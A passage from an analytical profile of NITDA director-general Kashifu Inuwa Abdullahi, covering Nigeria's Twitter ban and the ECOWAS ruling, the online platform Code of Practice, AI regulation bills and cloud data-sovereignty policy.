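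A critic of the ban wrote for CFR, an American foreign policy institute, that by January most Nigerians had either made alternative arrangements or resigned themselves to a long wait. A trader who moved her advertising to Instagram, for example, may have lost only some of her sales. However, the estimate does not account for what people could not say or read.

Abdullahi called the ban a "shared national sacrifice" and its gains "immeasurable". He listed revenue, training opportunities, better relations with Twitter and less cybercrime among the gains, but gave no figures. He argued that platforms could be "either a tool or a weapon", that every country was struggling to balance the two, and that the government's priority was "to adapt, not ban, Twitter". The government had, however, banned Twitter for seven months and used the ban as leverage in the talks he was describing.

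Global Voices objected that no civil society organisation took part in the negotiations. Abdullahi described the technical committee as made up of government agencies, which supports this claim.

The larger fear in the article was that the deal would let the government control what Nigerians could post. The journalist Tola Owoyele worried that officials would filter unwelcome tweets and track down the people who wrote them. The portals do not give officials that power, but Twitter had yielded to governments elsewhere. It had removed more than 500 accounts at the Indian government's request and, after Russia slowed its service, about 60% of the tweets Russia had banned. Nigeria would have found it easier to put similar pressure on a local company that had staff and owed taxes there.

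### The ECOWAS Court's judgment

The ECOWAS Court ruled on 14 July 2022, six months after Twitter returned. It had combined several lawsuits, including one from 176 Nigerians and the Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), a Nigerian rights group, and another from five organisations and four journalists.

The court found that Nigeria had violated their rights to freedom of expression, access to information and the media, and a fair hearing (IOL's *This is why an Ecowas court found last year's Twitter ban*). It ordered the government to bring its laws into line with international human rights standards and not to block the platform again, according to *Judgment* by Media Defence, which helped represent the journalists. Nigeria also had to pay the costs of the case.

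The court ruled against the state and did not rule on Abdullahi's conduct. But the judgment undercut his argument from January, when he treated the suspension as a legitimate way to "recalibrate" relations with a foreign company.

### The Code of Practice

On 13 June 2022, a month before the judgment, NITDA had published a draft code of practice for online platforms. Its spokeswoman, Hadiza Umar, described the code as an attempt to "recalibrate the relationship of Online Platforms with Nigerians" (TheNigeriaLawyer's *NITDA releases code of practice for online platforms operating in Nigeria*). Abdullahi had described the deal with Twitter in similar terms. The agency worked on the code with the telecommunications and broadcasting regulators, and the final version took effect on 26 September.

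According to Obia, who analysed the final text, the Code covers any website or service where users interact, including social networks, blogs, forums and streaming services, wherever the company has its headquarters. It puts duties on the platform, whereas earlier Nigerian laws mostly punished people for what they posted.

Those duties depend on the type of content. If a government agency believes that a post breaks the law, it must send the platform the link, the time of posting, the legal basis for the complaint and the relevant part of the law. The platform must acknowledge the notice and remove unlawful content within 48 hours. Anyone can ask a platform to remove intimate images published without consent, and the same deadline applies. For other unlawful content, users need only supply a link, and the platform must act as soon as reasonably practicable.

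Content that is harmful but legal has no such deadline. After a complaint, the platform assesses the risk of physical or psychological harm, how many people the post is reaching, and its social and cultural context in Nigeria. It must preserve what it removes and label the place where the post was.

Platforms with more than one million registered users in Nigeria must also incorporate there, keep a physical address, appoint a liaison officer and have people supervise their automated moderation. NITDA can impose these duties on a smaller platform for reasons such as security or public order. Platforms must file annual reports on complaints, removals and the protection of users.

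Rights groups had criticised the draft within days. Paradigm Initiative called it "a potential tool for the abuse" of rights (ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria's Code of practice 'potential tool for abuse' warns digital rights group*). Amnesty International sent NITDA a memorandum, *NITDA Code of Practice must comply with International Human Rights Law* (2022), on the same day that a coalition of Nigerian organisations sent its own.

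NITDA sent a representative to an online discussion with editors, lawyers and activists, according to CJID's *Critical Feedback* (2024). The agency also raised the threshold for the heaviest duties from 100,000 users in the draft to one million, which exempted many smaller services from them. This did not address the complaint about free speech, because most of the country's political argument takes place on the largest platforms.

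Some of that complaint still applies. The Code defines prohibited material partly by reference to ten other laws, including the Cybercrimes Act of 2015. CPJ noted that the ECOWAS Court had ruled in 2020 that this Act violated freedom of expression. If a government agency reports false information that threatens Nigeria's unity or peace, the platform must remove it and caution the person who published it. A government could easily describe a protest as such a threat.

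In *Analysis of the Enforcement of Nigeria's Code of Practice*, a brief for Paradigm Initiative, Suleiman (2025) adds that no independent body checks NITDA's decisions or hears appeals against removals. He also criticises a 24-hour removal deadline and the lack of any duty to preserve deleted posts. Obia, however, reads the final Code as setting a 48-hour deadline and requiring preservation. Suleiman may have carried these two criticisms over from his organisation's work on the draft, but his objection about oversight does not depend on them.

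### Compliance and enforcement

Abdullahi's 2025 CV cites the Code as evidence of his commitment to online safety. The Code had few visible results in its first two years. Obia wrote to NITDA in December 2023 to ask about enforcement but received no reply, and in October 2024 he found nothing about it on the agency's news page. NITDA released its first compliance report in December 2024.

In 2024, the latest year with figures, Google, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn removed 58.9 million posts and received 754,629 complaints, according to *Nigeria Issues 2024 Online Trust And Safety Compliance Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Balogun Harold. The companies restored about 420,000 posts after users appealed, less than 1% of those removed. This low share is weak evidence that the other removals were correct, since many people never appeal.

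NITDA has given two totals for the accounts that these companies closed. Its announcement in August 2025 put the number at 13,597,057 (Oluka, 2025, *Google, Microsoft, TikTok Lead Efforts in Tackling Online Harms*), while the law firm found 28,106,057 in the report. Abdullahi told a symposium that the companies had deactivated more than 28 million accounts (ITEdgeNews, *Tech Giants Remove 28 Million Fake and Harmful Accounts*). The totals differ by exactly 14,509,000, which suggests that somebody added or corrected a single rounded entry, but neither source explains the difference.

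Even if the total were correct, it would not measure the Code's effect. Google and TikTok delete fake accounts and abusive posts worldwide under their own rules. As Suleiman points out, NITDA does not separate voluntary removals from those made after its intervention or a court order. The public therefore cannot tell how many of the 58.9 million posts would have stayed up without the Code, or how many the government wanted removed.

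Timothy reported that X had supplied figures for 2023, when it reported closing about 1.2 million accounts, and that NITDA commended it for compliance. X filed nothing for 2024. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, did not use NITDA's template for its report, though it had met the requirements on incorporation, a physical presence and tax. In June 2026 NITDA and Meta began a partnership on young people's safety online (Idowu, 2026, *NITDA, Meta partner to strengthen youth online safety*).

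NITDA told Akintaro that breaking the Code was an offence but that it was still considering an appropriate penalty, because the Code does not set one. Instead, a breach of the Code counts as a breach of three existing laws, including the NITDA Act. The Act sets a fine of ₦200,000 for a first offence, which was worth about $130 in 2025. The Code rules out criminal liability for a platform's representatives.

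Obia notes that the Code also invokes the broadcasting law, which allows licences to be suspended, so the government could in theory use that law to shut out a platform. Doing this to X would repeat the ban that the ECOWAS Court had forbidden. His conclusion, which X's record so far supports, is that NITDA can probably enforce the Code against Nigerian websites but not against large foreign companies.

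### The NITDA bill and the overlap between regulators

A bill drafted in 2021 to replace the 2007 Act would have given NITDA stronger powers. It proposed licences for technology companies, a levy on their profits and penalties for operating without a licence. Technology companies objected that the bill would burden startups and duplicate other regulators' work. Later versions followed, but none has replaced the Act.

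The duplication continued in February 2026, when the Nigerian Communications Commission adopted its own Internet Code of Practice, with duties for online platforms (Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirements in Internet Code of Practice 2025*). In July, the communications minister, Bosun Tijani, told the commission, NITDA and the data protection regulator to stop enforcing recently issued platform rules where their responsibilities overlapped. A joint committee would propose a single framework, allAfrica reported.

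Tijani did not name NITDA's Code, but it probably remains in force, because it was almost four years old by then and he told the agencies to maintain the existing rules in the meantime. The communications commission has continued to prepare for its own code. In October 2026 it reported that only two of the 19 licensees it surveyed were fully ready (Umeh, 2026, *NCC survey finds gaps in licensees' readiness for Internet code*).

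## Artificial intelligence, cloud policy and his present role

### NITDA's AI centre and the national strategy

NITDA opened the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Abuja in 2020, a year after Abdullahi took charge. The centre does research, trains people and supports startups. It is the part of Nigeria's AI programme that belongs most clearly to his agency. Much of the rest comes from the communications ministry under Bosun Tijani, to whom Abdullahi reports.

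The ministry led work on the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the government's plan for developing, using and governing AI. It brought researchers and companies together in April 2024 to write the plan, with NITDA's centre taking part, and published a draft that August. *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, Adaramola's analysis for an association of privacy professionals, reports that for governance the strategy proposes national AI principles, a regulatory body, published terms for responsible development and a framework for managing risk.

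United Nations University introduced Abdullahi in April 2025 as having led national frameworks on AI, among other things. In the interview that followed, he credited Nigeria's progress on digital governance to President Tinubu's leadership and Tijani's guidance. His account seems more reliable about who was in charge.

Abdullahi also represented the minister, Tijani, at a workshop on technical standards in Abuja, where he said that Nigeria had moved beyond policy formulation and was now implementing the strategy, the trade publication IT Edge News reported. Tech Economy's report on the same speech said the current phase consisted of developing guidelines and regulatory frameworks.

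Responsibility for language models is similarly divided. In April 2024 Tijani announced a model for Nigerian languages, which the Nigerian company Awarri would build with support from partners including NITDA and its AI centre. The ministry launched the resulting model, N-ATLaS, in September 2025. It handles Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English.

Other recent AI initiatives are Tijani's alone. In June 2026 he launched his vision for a National AI Trust, which he described as the first institution of its kind in the world (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*). In November he told the Oxford Global Think Tank that the government was laying the foundation for AI adoption, and that its reforms needed private investment to produce jobs and businesses (Jeremiah, 2026, *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*).

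*Nigeria Ranks Africa's First On Global AI Ranking Index* (Odoh, 2026) reports that Nigeria ranked 38th in the world and first in Africa in the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. The ranking is some outside evidence that Nigeria is ahead of its neighbours on AI policy, but it cannot show how much of this is due to NITDA and how much to the ministry.

### Abdullahi's stated views on AI

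Abdullahi gave his fullest recent statement on AI in September 2026, in a keynote at an event held around the United Nations General Assembly. *UNGA 81* (Ajasa, 2026) reports that he urged leaders to make sure AI expands human capabilities without deepening existing inequalities. He said that access to the technology "must mean agency, not just consumption", and argued that AI systems must reflect the languages, cultures and values of the people they serve, and that those people must be able to understand and shape them.

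He gave the example of a farmer with no agricultural expert to consult. An AI assistant could help the farmer interpret the weather, understand the soil, diagnose a failing crop and find a buyer. He said he did not expect every Nigerian to become an AI expert, but that AI could "put expertise within the reach of every Nigerian". He organised Nigeria's plans under four headings: connect, skill, compute and create.

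Before the assistant in this example can help, the farmer needs a phone signal, enough digital literacy to use it and a model that understands the farmer's language. Abdullahi's first three headings correspond fairly well to these needs, and Nigeria is behind its own targets on at least one of them, digital literacy.

Abdullahi favours regulating AI early. ITWeb's *Nigeria plans to introduce AI regulations* summarises a Bloomberg interview in which he said that developers should build AI systems within defined boundaries, which would make it easier for the authorities to identify misuse by "bad actors". He said that firm safeguards would also let regulators spot risks and stop a harmful system before its use spreads, and that regulation should guide innovation "rather than outrun it".

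He has also made an economic argument for safeguards. At a data privacy workshop organised by the U.S. State Department, he said that a lack of trust hinders innovation and raises costs, while trust speeds progress, according to The Guardian (Nigeria). He said that data privacy, security and responsible use of AI are the ways to build trust. The argument is plausible, because sales are slow and expensive if every hospital has to investigate the security of every software supplier, and a shared, trusted standard would remove some of that work. But complying with a standard also costs money, so his argument holds only if the standard saves more than that.

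In April 2025 he described technology as a "neutral tool" for Nigeria's cultural and economic transformation, IT Edge News reported. This resembles his remark after the Twitter settlement that platforms could be a tool or a weapon, but it is harder to reconcile with his speech at the United Nations. A model trained mostly on English text will work badly for a Hausa-speaking farmer however well the farmer uses it, so the fault would lie in its design.

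He has named four risks: inequality, misuse, harmful deployment, and dependence on foreign infrastructure for systems that influence who gets credit or healthcare. In the published accounts of these speeches and interviews, he does not discuss severe or catastrophic risks, such as humans losing control of advanced AI or terrorists using it to make weapons, so his view on them is unknown.

### Proposed legal powers over AI

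The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, which the ministry proposed in 2024, would turn his preference for early regulation into legal powers. Abdullahi told United Nations University that it grew out of Nigeria's master plan for electronic government. Most of it concerns electronic records, contracts, digital signatures and online public services. The National Assembly's text, *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025), has 84 sections, 17 of which deal with AI and other emerging technologies.

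The bill would require AI systems to be fair, transparent, secure, non-discriminatory and subject to human oversight, Adaramola explains. Developers and the organisations that use their systems would have to manage risk in proportion to the harm a system could do. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in finance, public administration and surveillance, would also have to submit an annual assessment of each system's risks, safeguards and performance, according to ITWeb.

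Accounts differ on who would decide which systems are high-risk. Techpoint Africa reports that the bill itself names credit scoring, hiring tools and medical diagnostics. Adaramola reads it as leaving classification to NITDA, which would write regulations after considering six matters:

- the purpose and context of the system
- the nature and extent of its use
- how likely and how severe any damage would be
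- whether its effects on people's rights can be reversed
- how autonomous it is, and whether a human can intervene
- how much control the responsible party has over what it does

Under these criteria, an automated system that rejects loan applications would probably face stricter rules than one that sorts a bank's incoming emails, because a rejected applicant may lose a business opportunity for good, while a clerk can move a misfiled email.

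Senator Shuaib Salisu, the bill's sponsor, gave a third description in July 2026. He said the bill sorts AI systems into "about four or five" categories with different requirements for each, according to ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). He also said lawmakers had amended the bill in 2026. The three accounts may therefore describe different versions.

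NITDA would be able to audit companies for compliance, accredit AI auditors, order corrections and suspend a system that poses an imminent risk. It could also impose fines of up to ₦10 million (about $7,000) or 2% of a company's annual revenue in Nigeria.

Techpoint Africa reports that the higher of the two figures would apply. If so, the rule would be hardest on small companies. A startup with revenue of ₦50 million could be fined ₦10 million, or 20% of its revenue, while a bank with revenue of ₦100 billion could be fined ₦2 billion, or 2%. The 2% rate would apply only to companies with revenue of ₦500 million or more.

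The bill would also create a regulatory sandbox, which would let a company test a new product before meeting all the usual rules and help NITDA learn about the technology before it is widespread. The 2025 text provides for supervision during the test and allows the regulator to end a company's participation.

Under one provision outside the AI chapter, a commercial contract made by automated systems would be valid even if no human had reviewed it, subject to the data protection law. This could cover purchases that AI agents make from one another. Under another, an online service would lose its protection from liability for users' content if it failed to act quickly after the regulator told it that the content was being used to break the law. That would give NITDA a stronger way to enforce removals than its Code of Practice has provided.

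### Criticism and delay

WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) described NITDA's role under the bill as a "super-regulator". It is doubtful that the agency could fill that role. TechTrendsKE's *Nigeria steps into AI regulation* pointed to a gap between Nigeria's digital ambition and "the limits of institutional control". NITDA's struggle to make X comply with the Code of Practice supports this concern. Auditing an AI system also takes far more technical skill than checking whether a company has filed a report.

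Colin Nweke, a trade consultant who called the bill a milestone, told Channel Africa that it could make business more expensive in the short term because companies may have to add lawyers, compliance staff and reporting systems. Techpoint Africa argued that the startups most at risk are those that do not think of themselves as AI companies. For example, a lender that buys its credit-scoring software from another company could be responsible for a high-risk system.

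The sandbox partly addresses this objection, because it would let some young companies test products before bearing the full burden. Salisu replied to critics that the 78-page document "cannot be flawless" and would be open to further review. Abdullahi's answer, which he gave to Bloomberg, is that clear boundaries encourage beneficial uses of AI. Neither reply addresses the size of the fines for small companies or NITDA's capacity.

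allAfrica reported that public bodies at a public hearing in November 2025 endorsed the bill, but that the Office of the Head of Service, which manages the federal civil service, warned that parts of it overlapped with its own mandate and those of the civil service commission and the procurement bureau. The office also objected to giving the minister exclusive authority over the civil service's technology functions. Lawmakers promised to incorporate credible suggestions.

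Parliament is also considering a rival bill, introduced in 2025, which Adaramola notes would create a National AI Commission to oversee the technology. If both bills passed unchanged, Nigeria would have two AI regulators.

The government has repeatedly predicted that the main bill was about to pass. The Senate gave it a second reading in July 2025 (News Express, *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance*, 2025). At the November hearing, Tijani said Tinubu was waiting to sign it that month. By January 2026 the expected date was March. In July Salisu said the bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks. Lawmakers adjourned later that month until September (Ogundapo, *NASS Roundup*, 2026).

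The third reading is the latest stage on record, so the bill was probably still not law in early December 2026. The current National Assembly's term ends in June 2027. The previous Assembly never passed a 2021 bill to create an AI and robotics regulator.

### Cloud policy and data sovereignty

Abdullahi's other major theme in 2026 was the physical infrastructure that AI needs. Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power in someone else's data centre, and Nigerian organisations often rent from foreign companies. Data sovereignty is the principle that a country should control its important data, usually by requiring organisations to keep it within the country.

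NITDA already had a cloud computing policy when the ministry unveiled a new national one in August 2026, with a target of $750 million in investment within 24 months. *FG unveils national digital cloud policy, targets $750m investment in 24 months* (Idowu, 2026) describes the government's "collective purchasing power" as a central feature. If public bodies buy cloud services together, a company considering a data centre in Nigeria can expect a large customer from the start.

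At an industry conference in Nairobi in September, Abdullahi said that the National Cloud Infrastructure Strategy would turn data sovereignty rules into predictable demand that investors could build for (allAfrica's *Nigeria Links Data Sovereignty, Ai to Fresh Digital Infrastructure Investment* (2026)). He cited an existing requirement to process certain financial transactions within Nigeria. Banks that must process payments locally need local data centres.

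Requiring data to be stored in Nigeria attracts investors but can raise customers' costs. A hospital that must keep its records in the country has fewer suppliers to choose from, and those suppliers know it cannot switch to a cheaper one abroad. Local data centres must also cope with an unreliable electricity supply. Abdullahi said operators need not depend on the national grid and could use renewable energy, gas-fired generation or contracts with independent power producers. These alternatives could keep data centres running, but operators would probably pass the cost on to their customers.

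He addressed the burden on customers by limiting the rules to sensitive data, including financial and health records and intelligence. Organisations could keep such data in locally controlled facilities and use public cloud services for other work. A hospital might store patient files in Lagos but run its public website on a foreign company's servers. That would reduce the cost, though the hospital would need staff who could run both systems and keep patient data in the local one.

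At a technology show in Lagos earlier that month, he had rejected the charge that the policy would isolate Nigeria. He said he wanted foreign technology companies to invest and build there under Nigerian rules: "come to Nigeria, work with us and build with us" (ThisDay's *NITDA* (2026)). He added that Nigeria carries internet traffic for West and Central Africa, so its data centres could also serve landlocked neighbours. These extra customers would help spread the data centres' fixed costs, unless the neighbours adopt data sovereignty rules of their own.

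Some lawmakers want to go much further than Abdullahi. The Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill of 2025 would require foreign digital companies to store and process all their Nigerian users' data in the country, and NITDA would have to approve every transfer abroad. Companies that train AI on Nigerian data would pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue into an AI development fund and carry out at least 30% of the related research in Nigeria. Adaramola points out that the approval rule could conflict with the Nigeria Data Protection Act, which allows transfers without prior permission if there are suitable safeguards.

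So far the case for the policy rests on targets and reasoning. The government hopes to attract $750 million, and the test will be how much of that investors commit and what Nigerian customers then pay.

### A single regulatory interface and software standards

At the Nairobi conference, Abdullahi also called for a single regulatory interface, so that investors in large projects would not have to deal with several agencies with overlapping responsibilities. He said the agencies should coordinate among themselves and give each business one point of contact, faster licences and clear timelines (Ojuokaiye (2026), in *NITDA Pushes Single Regulatory Interface To Attract Digital Investment*). He said that investors want the government to act as "a single, cohesive unit".

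A company building a data centre, for example, may have to deal with different authorities over telecommunications, electricity, data protection and cloud standards. If each authority starts its review only after the one before has finished, the delays add up. A shared interface could let the reviews run at the same time.

NITDA is part of the problem Abdullahi described. Two months earlier, Tijani had told it and two other regulators to stop enforcing recent platform rules that overlapped. Abdullahi's proposal would require NITDA to share authority as well as information, unless he expects it to run the interface, which is unclear from the report of his speech.

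NITDA's 2026 software framework introduces standards for design, secure coding, testing and certification before deployment, according to Agaka's (2026) opinion article, *NITDA’s new framework and the future of Nigeria’s digital ecosystem*. Secure coding means writing programs that avoid known weaknesses, such as a login form that lets an attacker send commands to the database.

The framework could complement IT project clearance, because a sound plan can still produce bad software, and testing the finished product is the way to find out. Certification will add a step for developers, and whether it improves software will depend on how thorough the testing is.

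### His position at the end of 2026

Abdullahi's term runs to 2027, and no report of his departure or replacement had appeared by early December 2026. In November, he spoke in Kano about Nigerian technology talent and local computing capacity, according to allAfrica. He also appeared that week in ThisDay's *Nigerian Youth Must Lead Global Tech Space, Says NITDA DG* (2026).

President Tinubu signed a new identity law on 26 June (State House's *President Tinubu assents NIMC Act 2026*). It made the National Identity Management Commission the country's root certification authority, Tech Economy reported. A root authority vouches for the organisations that issue digital certificates, so every certificate beneath it depends on its security. Three weeks after the signing, Abdullahi's agency, NITDA, began handing over the public key infrastructure to the commission. The two agencies also agreed to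 work together on cybersecurity and on enrolling people for national identity numbers, according to Ojuokaiye.

The transfer may complicate the digital economy bill. The bill's 2025 text puts a regulator, which Adaramola identifies as NITDA, in charge of certifying companies that provide digital signature services. But the new identity law puts digital signatures under the identity commission. Unless lawmakers have already changed the bill, they will need to decide how the two agencies divide the work.

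In November NITDA and the Independent Corrupt Practices and Other Related Offences Commission, a federal anti-corruption agency, launched a disclosure platform for Nigeria's 774 local government areas. Each council is to have a website where residents can follow its allocations, budget, spending, procurement and projects (Ojuokaiye (2026), in *NITDA, ICPC Deploy Technology To Strengthen Local Government Accountability*). The platform will work only if councils publish complete and timely figures. The pilot is in Nasarawa State, whose governor, Abdullahi Sule, promised that people would know what money the councils had received, when it arrived and how they were using it.
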